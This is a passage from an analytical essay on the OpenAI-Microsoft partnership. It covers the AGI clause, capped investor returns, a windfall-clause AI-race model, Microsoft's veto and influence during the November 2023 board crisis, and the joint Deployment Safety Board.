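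OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing probably added to the pressure to drop the clause. The Information reported that the cap would help OpenAI's pitch to investors, and at the time some executives thought a listing could come by the end of 2026. Investors can estimate the cost of paying 20% of revenue until 2030 or until the cap is reached much more easily than the cost of payments that stop when unnamed experts decide that AGI has been reached under an unpublished definition.

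Both chief executives had also lost patience with the term AGI. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed the idea of companies declaring that they had reached AGI, and in August Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. In a joint podcast after the October deal, they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

The companies said they dropped the clause because they wanted simplicity and "greater predictability", and all the reasons in the public record are commercial. They didn't claim that another protection had made the clause unnecessary.

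### Who gained from declaring, delaying or disputing AGI?

The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI two reasons to want an earlier verified declaration of AGI. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it until the declaration, it would save $10 billion for each year sooner the declaration came. The declaration would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI could sell the same technology elsewhere.

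On the other hand, OpenAI needed Microsoft. The Daily Star's columnist notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned over $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 in response to the demands of AI. If OpenAI had cut off its largest backer, it might have struggled to raise money or find computing capacity, especially while Azure was its only cloud provider. Declaring AGI would have hurt OpenAI least once it had other suppliers, and by then the companies were close to removing the clause.

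Microsoft gained as OpenAI's models became more capable, but stood to lose if anyone called the result AGI. Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and taking on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported. He wanted to ensure Microsoft had access to the IP the partnership produced. Microsoft would therefore have had good reason to dispute any AGI declaration, and before October 2025 it would have had to do so without a panel. In the invented example, each year of delay was worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

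Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold of this kind may reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do, and gradual changes to the definition. The argument is plausible, but they give no example of either company softening a test result because of the contract. The companies did change the definition, from the 2019 wording to the 2023 profit test, but they did so by agreement and may have had several reasons.

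The clause's financial incentives were a problem for safety even if nobody acted on them. OpenAI and Microsoft knew more than almost anyone about what OpenAI's models could do, and the clause gave both companies a financial reason, unrelated to risk, to care whether those models were labeled AGI. By 2026 the label was in dispute. Fletcher and Khan cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who have suggested that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI.

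The April amendment largely removed this problem. OpenAI now pays the same percentage whatever its models can do, so whether it calls a new system AGI doesn't affect what it owes.

### A safeguard or a bargaining chip?

The case for the clause is strongest in its 2019 form. Microsoft, a company with shareholders to satisfy, agreed in writing that its commercial rights would exclude the most powerful technology it was paying for. OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose mission was to benefit humanity, would decide when the exclusion applied. If the board judged a system too consequential to be an ordinary product, OpenAI could refuse Microsoft a licence, and Microsoft couldn't sue merely over the refusal. OpenAI treated the exclusion as part of its governance and described it alongside the board's duties on its public page *Our structure*. The current version of that page no longer includes it.

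The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI might build a benign superintelligence, pay its investors the limited return they were promised, tell them "bye" and go back to working for humanity. The investors would have no legal recourse. Something like this had to be possible for the clause to work. OpenAI's board had to be willing to give up a great deal of money, and the company had to be able to survive without Microsoft's support.

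Even then, the clause restricted only what Microsoft could do with the system. OpenAI could declare AGI and release the system to the public the next day without breaching the clause. It could also train a larger successor, skip its safety tests or sell access to other customers. Microsoft's licence still covered any dangerous model that fell short of the AGI definition. And if Microsoft was the more careful of the two companies, cutting off its access would have removed a check on OpenAI.

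Unlike the AGI clause, another term in the October 2025 agreement set a condition on releasing models. It allowed OpenAI to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies haven't disclosed these criteria, which may exist to protect Microsoft's sales or to keep dangerous capabilities out of public hands.

There is better evidence that the clause served as leverage than that it served as a safeguard, though much of that evidence comes from press reports. Fortune described OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that it had caused tension. The 2023 test tied the trigger to investors' maximum profits. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted an outside check on its declarations in the same agreement that secured Microsoft's support for its restructuring. Six months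 later, it gave up the clause in another commercial settlement. There is no public sign that anyone negotiated to keep the clause for safety reasons.

The 2019 version may still have been sincere, since a board can hold a power for good reasons and later find that its main use is in negotiation. But OpenAI stood to gain the most from this power by trading it away, which would reduce its value to the public.

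The old ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI without OpenAI may have held back development more directly than the AGI clause did. The ban was probably meant to protect OpenAI from a competitor, but under it one of the world's richest companies had agreed not to pursue AGI alone. The companies lifted the ban in October 2025. By June 2026, Microsoft had decided to show that it could reach superintelligence by itself, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026).

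## Did capping investors' returns weaken the pursuit of profit?

OpenAI's 2019 contracts also capped investors' returns, and any profits above the caps would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI was still losing money when it removed the caps in October 2025, so they apparently never stopped a payment. If the caps restrained OpenAI or its investors, they did so by changing what people expected to earn.

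### The 2019 terms

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which can't sell shares in its profits. In March 2019 it set up a commercial company controlled by the nonprofit's board, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above it would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected the nonprofit's share to be by far the larger if the company succeeded.

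OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each cap separately and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds as the company made progress. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not in the first round, and later investors were to have different caps. The online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", and interprets this as the cap for new investors.

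The same documents contained other protections. Investors and employees had to sign a statement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI group company whose members included employees, adds that the company might never make a profit and is free to reinvest all its cash in research. Investors' returns were therefore capped, with no guaranteed minimum and no date by which OpenAI had to pay them. These protections could have existed without a cap, and they gave the board more direct support than the cap did if it wanted to put safety ahead of revenue.

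### What a $10 million stake could earn

TechCrunch illustrated the first-round cap with a $10 million investment, which would reach its limit after returning $1 billion. To see what happens before then, suppose the stake entitles its owner to 1% (an invented figure) of everything OpenAI pays out.

- If OpenAI pays out $20 billion, the investor gets $200 million. The cap has no effect.
- If OpenAI pays out $100 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and has reached the cap.
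- If OpenAI pays out $300 billion, the investor's 1% would be $3 billion. The investor still gets $1 billion, and the other $2 billion goes to the nonprofit.

An exhibit at the trial of Musk's lawsuit listed real stakes of about this size. The Next Web reports that the University of Michigan had invested $20 million, a fund of the startup investor Y Combinator $10 million, and Khosla Ventures and a foundation of Reid Hoffman's $50 million each. The exhibit listed a "target redemption value" of $2 billion for Michigan's stake, exactly 100 times the investment. That looks like the most Michigan could have received under the cap, though The Next Web treats it as the stake's current worth.

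### Who would be paid first

A cap limits how much an investor can receive, but the order of payment affects how likely the investor is to receive that amount. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees were first in line to be paid, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit got what was left after everyone had reached their limit. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) also places Michigan ahead of Microsoft. Neither account quotes the contract.

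The nonprofit would have had to wait while a very large sum went to others. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to pay every investor its target. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that this total included a target for the nonprofit. That target was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property. Microsoft's target was about 15 times the nonprofit's.

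Schizer used these figures to argue that the nonprofit had made a poor bargain, since it would get only 2.2% of the first $275 billion. That leaves out the nonprofit's main benefit, its claim on everything beyond that amount. But the claim was worth something only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

### Microsoft's $92 billion

A document from the trial supports the leaked figure for the cap on Microsoft's profits. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. Nadella confirmed the numbers in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

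A footnote in the memo said that the cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025. Four increases would have more than doubled it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The table assumes one increase a year and no payments to Microsoft in the meantime. It also leaves out the inflation adjustment that, according to Luciano-Adams, the agreement provided for.

| Year | Microsoft's cap | Multiple of $13bn |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | $92.0bn | 7.1 |
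| 2025 | $110.4bn | 8.5 |
| 2026 | $132.5bn | 10.2 |
| 2027 | $159.0bn | 12.2 |
| 2028 | $190.8bn | 14.7 |

By 2035 Microsoft's cap would have reached about $684 billion. A cap that grows this fast is closer to a limit on the yearly rate of return than on the total return. If OpenAI's value had grown by 15% a year, the cap would have become harder to reach every year.

Schizer testified that the 20% increases would also reduce what was left for the nonprofit. If they applied to the whole $275 billion, the first increase alone would have put another $55 billion ahead of the nonprofit's claim. This gave the nonprofit, whose board controlled OpenAI, a financial reason to want large profits soon, although a cap meant as a safeguard should weaken that incentive.

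### Does a cap make investors more cautious?

The usual argument for a cap is that investors with less to gain will take fewer risks. Whether they do depends on how close they are to the cap. An investor who has received $200 million of a possible $1 billion gains as much from the next dollar as an investor with no cap.

Suppose an investor's returns are capped at $1 billion, and the developer must choose between a careful launch and a rushed one. The careful launch would earn the investor $400 million for certain. The rushed launch has a 50% chance of earning $900 million and a 50% chance of earning nothing, for an average of $450 million. An investor who cares only about the average would prefer to rush, and the cap doesn't change this because even the best outcome is below it.

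Now suppose the rushed launch has a 10% chance of earning $5 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, it is worth $500 million on average to the investor, who again prefers to rush. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the rushed launch is worth $100 million on average and the investor prefers the careful one.

So a cap can discourage projects with a small chance of enormous profits, which is the best argument for OpenAI's version. In 2019 OpenAI thought AGI might bring profits on that scale. Defenders can also say that the cap attracted investors who accepted the mission (OpenAI described its first backers as "mission-aligned") and that it reserved the largest gains for the public. The last claim is about fairness and could be true even if the cap never affected a product launch.

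Most decisions at a developer are more like the first example. They concern this year's product, price or release date, and the money at stake is well below the cap. In the same month as the $92 billion memo, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked if he had a preference, and Nadella replied that "getting this in place sooner is best", according to court filings reported by GeekWire. In February 2021, Altman had told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Musk's lawyers chose which documents to file, so these messages may not be typical. But they show that a capped investor could still want revenue quickly, and that OpenAI's chief executive was eager to provide it.

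Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted from the start that the cap would matter. In July 2019 she wrote to colleagues that it was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure if OpenAI succeeded. The cap limited the return on Microsoft's investment but not what Microsoft could earn by selling computing power to OpenAI. Even after reaching the cap, Microsoft would have had a reason to want OpenAI to train larger models and serve more customers.

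The cap also did not reduce the nonprofit's own financial interest in extreme success. Apart from its $6.08 billion target, the nonprofit would have earned nothing until everyone else had reached their limits, after which it would have received all further profits. Someone in that position who cared only about money would favour the long shots that the cap made less attractive to investors. The nonprofit's directors had good reasons to resist such bets, because they had a duty to the mission and most of them could not hold a stake. But the cap added little to this protection, which came from the directors' duties and judgement.

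### The windfall clause

OpenAI's cap applied only to OpenAI. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise many developers could make to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Such profits are unlikely, so signing costs a company little of its expected income.

The windfall clause was originally proposed as a way to share the benefits of AI fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined whether it could also make competition between developers safer by adding it to an older mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

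In that model, each firm has a random capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing. At *e* = 1, losing to another firm is as bad as a disaster.

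When firms know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead, *Δ*, limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second firm would have to lower its own to *s* − *Δ* to overtake, and its expected payoff would also be *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and if the leader were any safer, the second firm would do better by overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

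A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Let *τ* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d* how bad firms consider the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity then falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If the firms in the example pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half of what it wins, because disaster is much less likely. A pledge of about 65% would eliminate the risk.

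#### When firms would sign

Bova and colleagues first considered firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In their main example, with two firms and enmity of 0.5, both would pledge the whole prize if they thought donating it was at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms became more willing to sign as the race became more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the paper's formula raises the limit from about 40% to about 67%, so firms would sign even if they would rather see a competitor win than give the money away.

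Bova and colleagues then consider firms that already know their positions. If *d* is 0.5 or less, there is some pledge that every firm would accept, unless the leader is already completely safe. They conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to abandon the clause later.

#### What the model assumes

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. There is one winner, a disaster hurts all firms equally, and no firm can make windfall profits without risking a disaster. Firms also always keep their promises. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is a problem, and cite O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

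These conditions make the model weak support for a cap like OpenAI's. Safety improves in the model because losing becomes less bad, and OpenAI's cap did little to make losing less bad. If Google had reached AGI first, OpenAI's investors would have had no share of Google's profits, and Google had made no matching promise to the public. OpenAI's investors therefore had as much reason as before to fear coming second.

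Renegotiation is a more serious problem. Bova and colleagues find that firms usually prefer keeping the clause to having none. But they also find that a leader would want to weaken a strong early clause once it knew it was ahead, and they leave repeated negotiation to later research. OpenAI's caps weakened in this way when the parties first agreed to let them grow by 20% a year, then replaced them with ordinary shares.

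### October 2025: the caps go

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abandon the capped-profit structure. In May 2025, it explained that caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many companies building AGI. It wanted "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Some investors had reportedly made their funding conditional on a restructuring. The caps ended with the October 2025 restructuring, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares.

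OpenAI's explanation is only partly convincing. If competition had made extreme profits unlikely, the caps would have cost investors very little, giving them little reason to want the caps removed. The complexity of the old structure was a better argument, because dozens of separate caps and a payment order make a stake hard to value. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation, testified that the new company could attract a broader range of investment. Fortune (2025) reported that he also argued the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company's success and pay for its charitable work.

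The critics' main objection was that the public had lost its claim on the largest gains. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from a group that included a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, listed the caps among six safeguards at risk. The group wrote that giving up the caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. But they put more weight on OpenAI's legal duty to place its mission above profit, and left the caps out of their main requests.

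The table uses Schizer's figures for a rough test of the objection. It compares what the nonprofit would get from a given total payout, made all at once, under the 2023 terms and under the new ones. It leaves out the nonprofit's own $6 billion target, investors who joined after 2023, and any new shares that would shrink the 26% stake.

| Total paid out | 2023 terms | 2023 terms after four 20% increases | 26% stake |
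|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $0 | $0 | $52bn |
| $500bn | $225bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $1 trillion | $725bn | $430bn | $260bn |
| $5 trillion | $4,725bn | $4,430bn | $1,300bn |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI earns trillions. The critics were therefore right about extreme outcomes, which were what the caps were for. But the nonprofit now has a stake that is valuable even without such outcomes. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year, though it has pledged $25 billion for health and for helping society cope with AI.

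The change helped investors most where returns were highest. Microsoft's new stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, on an investment that GeekWire put at $13.8 billion. By May 2026, 24/7 Wall St. estimated the stake at more than $228 billion, when the old cap would have been about $132 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a share price depends on expected profits, whereas the cap limited money actually paid. Even so, the cap seems to have started to matter to Microsoft at about the time OpenAI removed it.

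The conversion also removed the cap on employees' profit units, according to the National Law Review. Employees can now gain without limit if the company's value rises. This may affect safety more than the change for investors, because employees train the models, test them and recommend when to release them.

Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring, which might have restored the caps. OpenAI won the case in May 2026, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy whose expert testified about the restructuring.

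## Could Microsoft veto OpenAI's decisions, and did it?

Microsoft could block certain major decisions by OpenAI's commercial arm, so OpenAI needed its approval to remove the caps in October 2025. The decisions known to require approval concern the company's structure and finances. No public evidence shows that Microsoft could veto the training or release of a model, and a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had never refused a request for approval.

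### Where the veto came from

In 2019 OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply money and a general partner runs the business. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

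Each major decision needed a majority vote of the limited partners, weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the others together could not pass or block anything. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit for The Verge, reported testimony that all the limited partners had these rights. Microsoft's veto therefore came from the size of its investment, not from a clause written for it. It would have lost the veto if other investors had contributed more than half of the money.

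Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged under cross-examination in May 2026 that Microsoft's share had reached 98% at one point, GeekWire reported. He agreed that Microsoft had held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, and said it had never rejected a request. In an earlier deposition he had said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. That is consistent with holding approval rights if he meant votes on the board, where Microsoft had no seat.

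The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) read the contracts for a merger inquiry. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. A director could have voted on matters that the approval rights didn't cover, such as who ran the company.

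Under the 2023 agreement, investors voted only on matters related to "typical financial investor protections". The nonprofit controlled strategy and daily operations, and OpenAI decided which models to develop. Microsoft had a separate say in releases through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that reviewed models. The CMA's public text mentions one further governance right that Microsoft held, but the description is redacted.

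### What Microsoft got for its consent

In his deposition, Wetter confirmed that the approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have stopped both the conversion and the funding round by withholding consent.

The companies bargained over how much of the new corporation Microsoft would own. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion, according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed. A low valuation presumably suited Microsoft, which was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares. For example, a claim worth $100 billion would be two-thirds of a company worth $150 billion, but less than a third of one worth $353 billion. The companies settled on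 a 32.5% stake, which new investment then diluted to 27%. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity.

A year earlier, in October 2024, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use something, blacked out in the public text, as leverage over the restructuring and so increase its influence. The CMA called it a type of investor protection, which fits the approval right, and added that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI had an interest in making Microsoft look overbearing to a regulator, so its complaint needs some caution. But it shows how Microsoft could have used its veto without ever rejecting a request. If the two sides agreed on terms first, Microsoft would already have decided to accept the request by the time OpenAI formally made it.

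OpenAI says that since the conversion, only its foundation has held special voting and governance rights, which let it appoint every director of the new corporation. The deal also lifted a restriction on raising capital dating from 2019, according to Fortune. The terms OpenAI and Microsoft published include no approval right for Microsoft, and a 27% stake is too small to decide an ordinary majority vote alone. But large shareholders often keep some protections by contract, so Microsoft may still have a veto over some decisions, such as a merger. OpenAI's registration statement, if it became public, would probably show whether Microsoft has one.

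The one approval right that clearly concerns safety belongs to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, not to Microsoft. OpenAI promised the committee this "effective approval right" in its October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

### Influence or control?

UK merger law distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy and de facto control of it. An investor that can veto proposals may have material influence, but it has de facto control only if it can determine the policy itself. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence since 2019.

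OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control of this kind, but changed its account in September 2024. Its new submission described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The public version redacts the names of the inputs.

The CMA found that Microsoft had relatively few formal governance rights but had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. Microsoft also had influence through its supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's technology. Some of these rights required OpenAI to get Microsoft's consent for certain commercial activities. Early in the inquiry, both companies described the consent terms to the CMA, which then found "numerous instances" in internal documents that apparently contradicted their account, though the details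 are blacked out.

Two of the CMA's examples are partly readable. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API instead. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft eventually seemed content with a deal. OpenAI also acted against Microsoft's interests at times. In August 2023, it launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's existing customers.

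All these examples concern sales and competition. The CMA was investigating competition, so it had little reason to record a dispute about safety. The absence of one from its decision is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

The timing also mattered to the finding, because the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, including a January 2025 agreement that let OpenAI buy some capacity elsewhere. The CMA did not say whether it would have found control a year earlier. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The group pointed to the British government's call for regulators to support economic growth.

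Microsoft's executives had wondered how their position looked. A January 2026 court order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, quotes notes from an October 2020 meeting that say "we are effectively owning", presumably meaning OpenAI. In an unsuccessful claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, Musk's lawyers argued that its approval rights amounted to control. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

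Microsoft also had unusually good access to information. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology.

### November 2023: influence without a vote

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, had written a report for the others. According to Piedmont Exedra, the report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". So safety was at least part of the directors' case.

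None of Microsoft's known approval rights covered the choice of chief executive, and OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman. GeekWire reported that Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Nadella never got a clear explanation of the dismissal, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

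By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and promised shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night, after the board had appointed a different interim chief executive, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then signed a petition threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join.

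Microsoft's offer made this threat much more credible. Employees who resigned without another job would have risked losing a great deal of money, but now they could expect Microsoft to make up the loss. Microsoft's licence would probably also have let them keep working with much of the same technology. Sutskever voted to bring Altman back because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote "a Hail Mary". The board reinstated Altman on Tuesday night.

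#### Choosing the new board

While Altman was negotiating his return, he asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported that he acknowledged in court objecting because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Neither was on the board that Altman proposed that evening. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, later became a director.

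Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The CMA's findings partly support him. It found that Microsoft had little direct contact with the board during the crisis, that Altman passed on Microsoft's views about new directors, and that Microsoft's role in choosing them was not decisive. It considered Microsoft influential but not the driver of events, because OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition. But it also concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

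As Nadella said, the board had no legal duty to listen to him. But his views were hard to ignore, because most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft while the directors negotiated. Altman evidently thought Microsoft's agreement mattered, since he asked its executives when he proposed the new board, "can you guys live with it?"

Microsoft did not use this influence to strengthen safety oversight. When asked in court why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to ensure "that OpenAI doesn't blow up". On the Monday of the crisis, he had called for changes to OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board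 that December and gave it up in July 2024.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, whether or not they were right to do so, but their decision lasted less than a week. The crisis shows that a partner can have more influence over a decision it has no vote on than over many that need its consent, and that this influence can work against a board trying to use its own powers.

### What does an unused veto show?

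Wetter testified that Microsoft never rejected a request. OpenAI may have avoided asking for anything Microsoft would refuse, in which case the veto worked as a deterrent. Or Microsoft may not have wanted to refuse, because what helped OpenAI grow also made money for Microsoft.

The number of refusals doesn't show whether Microsoft would have approved everything or OpenAI dropped the proposals it expected Microsoft to refuse. Suppose OpenAI considers 50 major proposals. If it expects Microsoft to refuse five and drops them, Microsoft receives 45 requests and approves them all. If Microsoft would have approved everything, it receives 50 requests and approves them all. An outsider sees no refusals in either case.

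There is some evidence of deterrence. OpenAI complained about Microsoft's leverage before the restructuring and had to agree on terms with Microsoft before converting. The abandoned collaboration in 2023 may be another example, although the public text doesn't explain why it failed. In both cases, Microsoft's interests were commercial. No public document shows OpenAI delaying or changing a plan because it expected Microsoft to object on safety grounds.

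The evidence of shared interests is stronger. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, and in April 2022 he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had little reason to refuse funding or a restructuring that would help OpenAI expand, as long as Microsoft got a good share of the gains.

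Both explanations are probably partly true: OpenAI had to take account of Microsoft's wishes where their interests conflicted, but those interests rarely conflicted over growth. The same two possibilities apply to giving a partner a veto over model releases. The threat of a veto might lead a developer to finish its safety tests before asking for approval, so that the partner never needs to refuse. But if the partner profits from every release, the developer can expect approval whether or not it has finished the tests.

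Better evidence would come from what happened before each request. OpenAI's drafts and emails could show whether staff dropped or changed proposals because they expected Microsoft to refuse, and why. Microsoft's records could show how many requests it received, whether anyone recommended refusing one, and what conditions it set. The most useful case would be a proposal that Microsoft expected to be very profitable but that worried Microsoft's safety staff. If OpenAI reduced the risk before asking, that would suggest the possibility of a veto had deterred it. If Microsoft approved the proposal unchanged over its staff's objections, that would suggest its financial interest had outweighed their concerns.

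The CMA may already have some of this evidence. It reviewed both companies' internal documents on the 2023 agreements and how they worked in practice, including an August 2023 strategy paper by Microsoft's senior management. The public decision does not disclose the option described in that paper.

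## Did the joint safety review by OpenAI and Microsoft hold back any release?

No public evidence shows that the Deployment Safety Board, Microsoft's only known way to have a say in releases, ever delayed or stopped a model's release, though it may have withheld approval from two GPT-4 features. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public before the board had reviewed it, and faced no known penalty.

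### How the review was supposed to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the review process in 2021, before any law required one. They agreed on "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably covers Microsoft putting an OpenAI model into its own products, such as the Bing search engine.

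Staff at the companies then prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, this work included evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do. According to Microsoft, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, by October 2023.

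For safety purposes, this was a much better trigger than the one in the AGI clause because it depended on a model's capabilities rather than its potential earnings, and it applied before release. But the companies didn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which models needed a review.

There seems to be no public record of who sat on the board, how many members each company appointed, or how the board settled disagreements. It is therefore unclear whether either company could have blocked a release on its own. If the two had equal votes, each could have done so if a release needed a majority, but not if a tie let the release go ahead.

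It is also unclear whether a contract required the review. Microsoft wrote that the companies had created the process because they anticipated a need for it, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". That sounds more like a shared practice than a contractual duty. But the companies signed a new agreement in 2021, the year the review began, so an unpublished term could have required it. If there was no such term, either company could have stopped taking part without breaching a contract.

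### The India test

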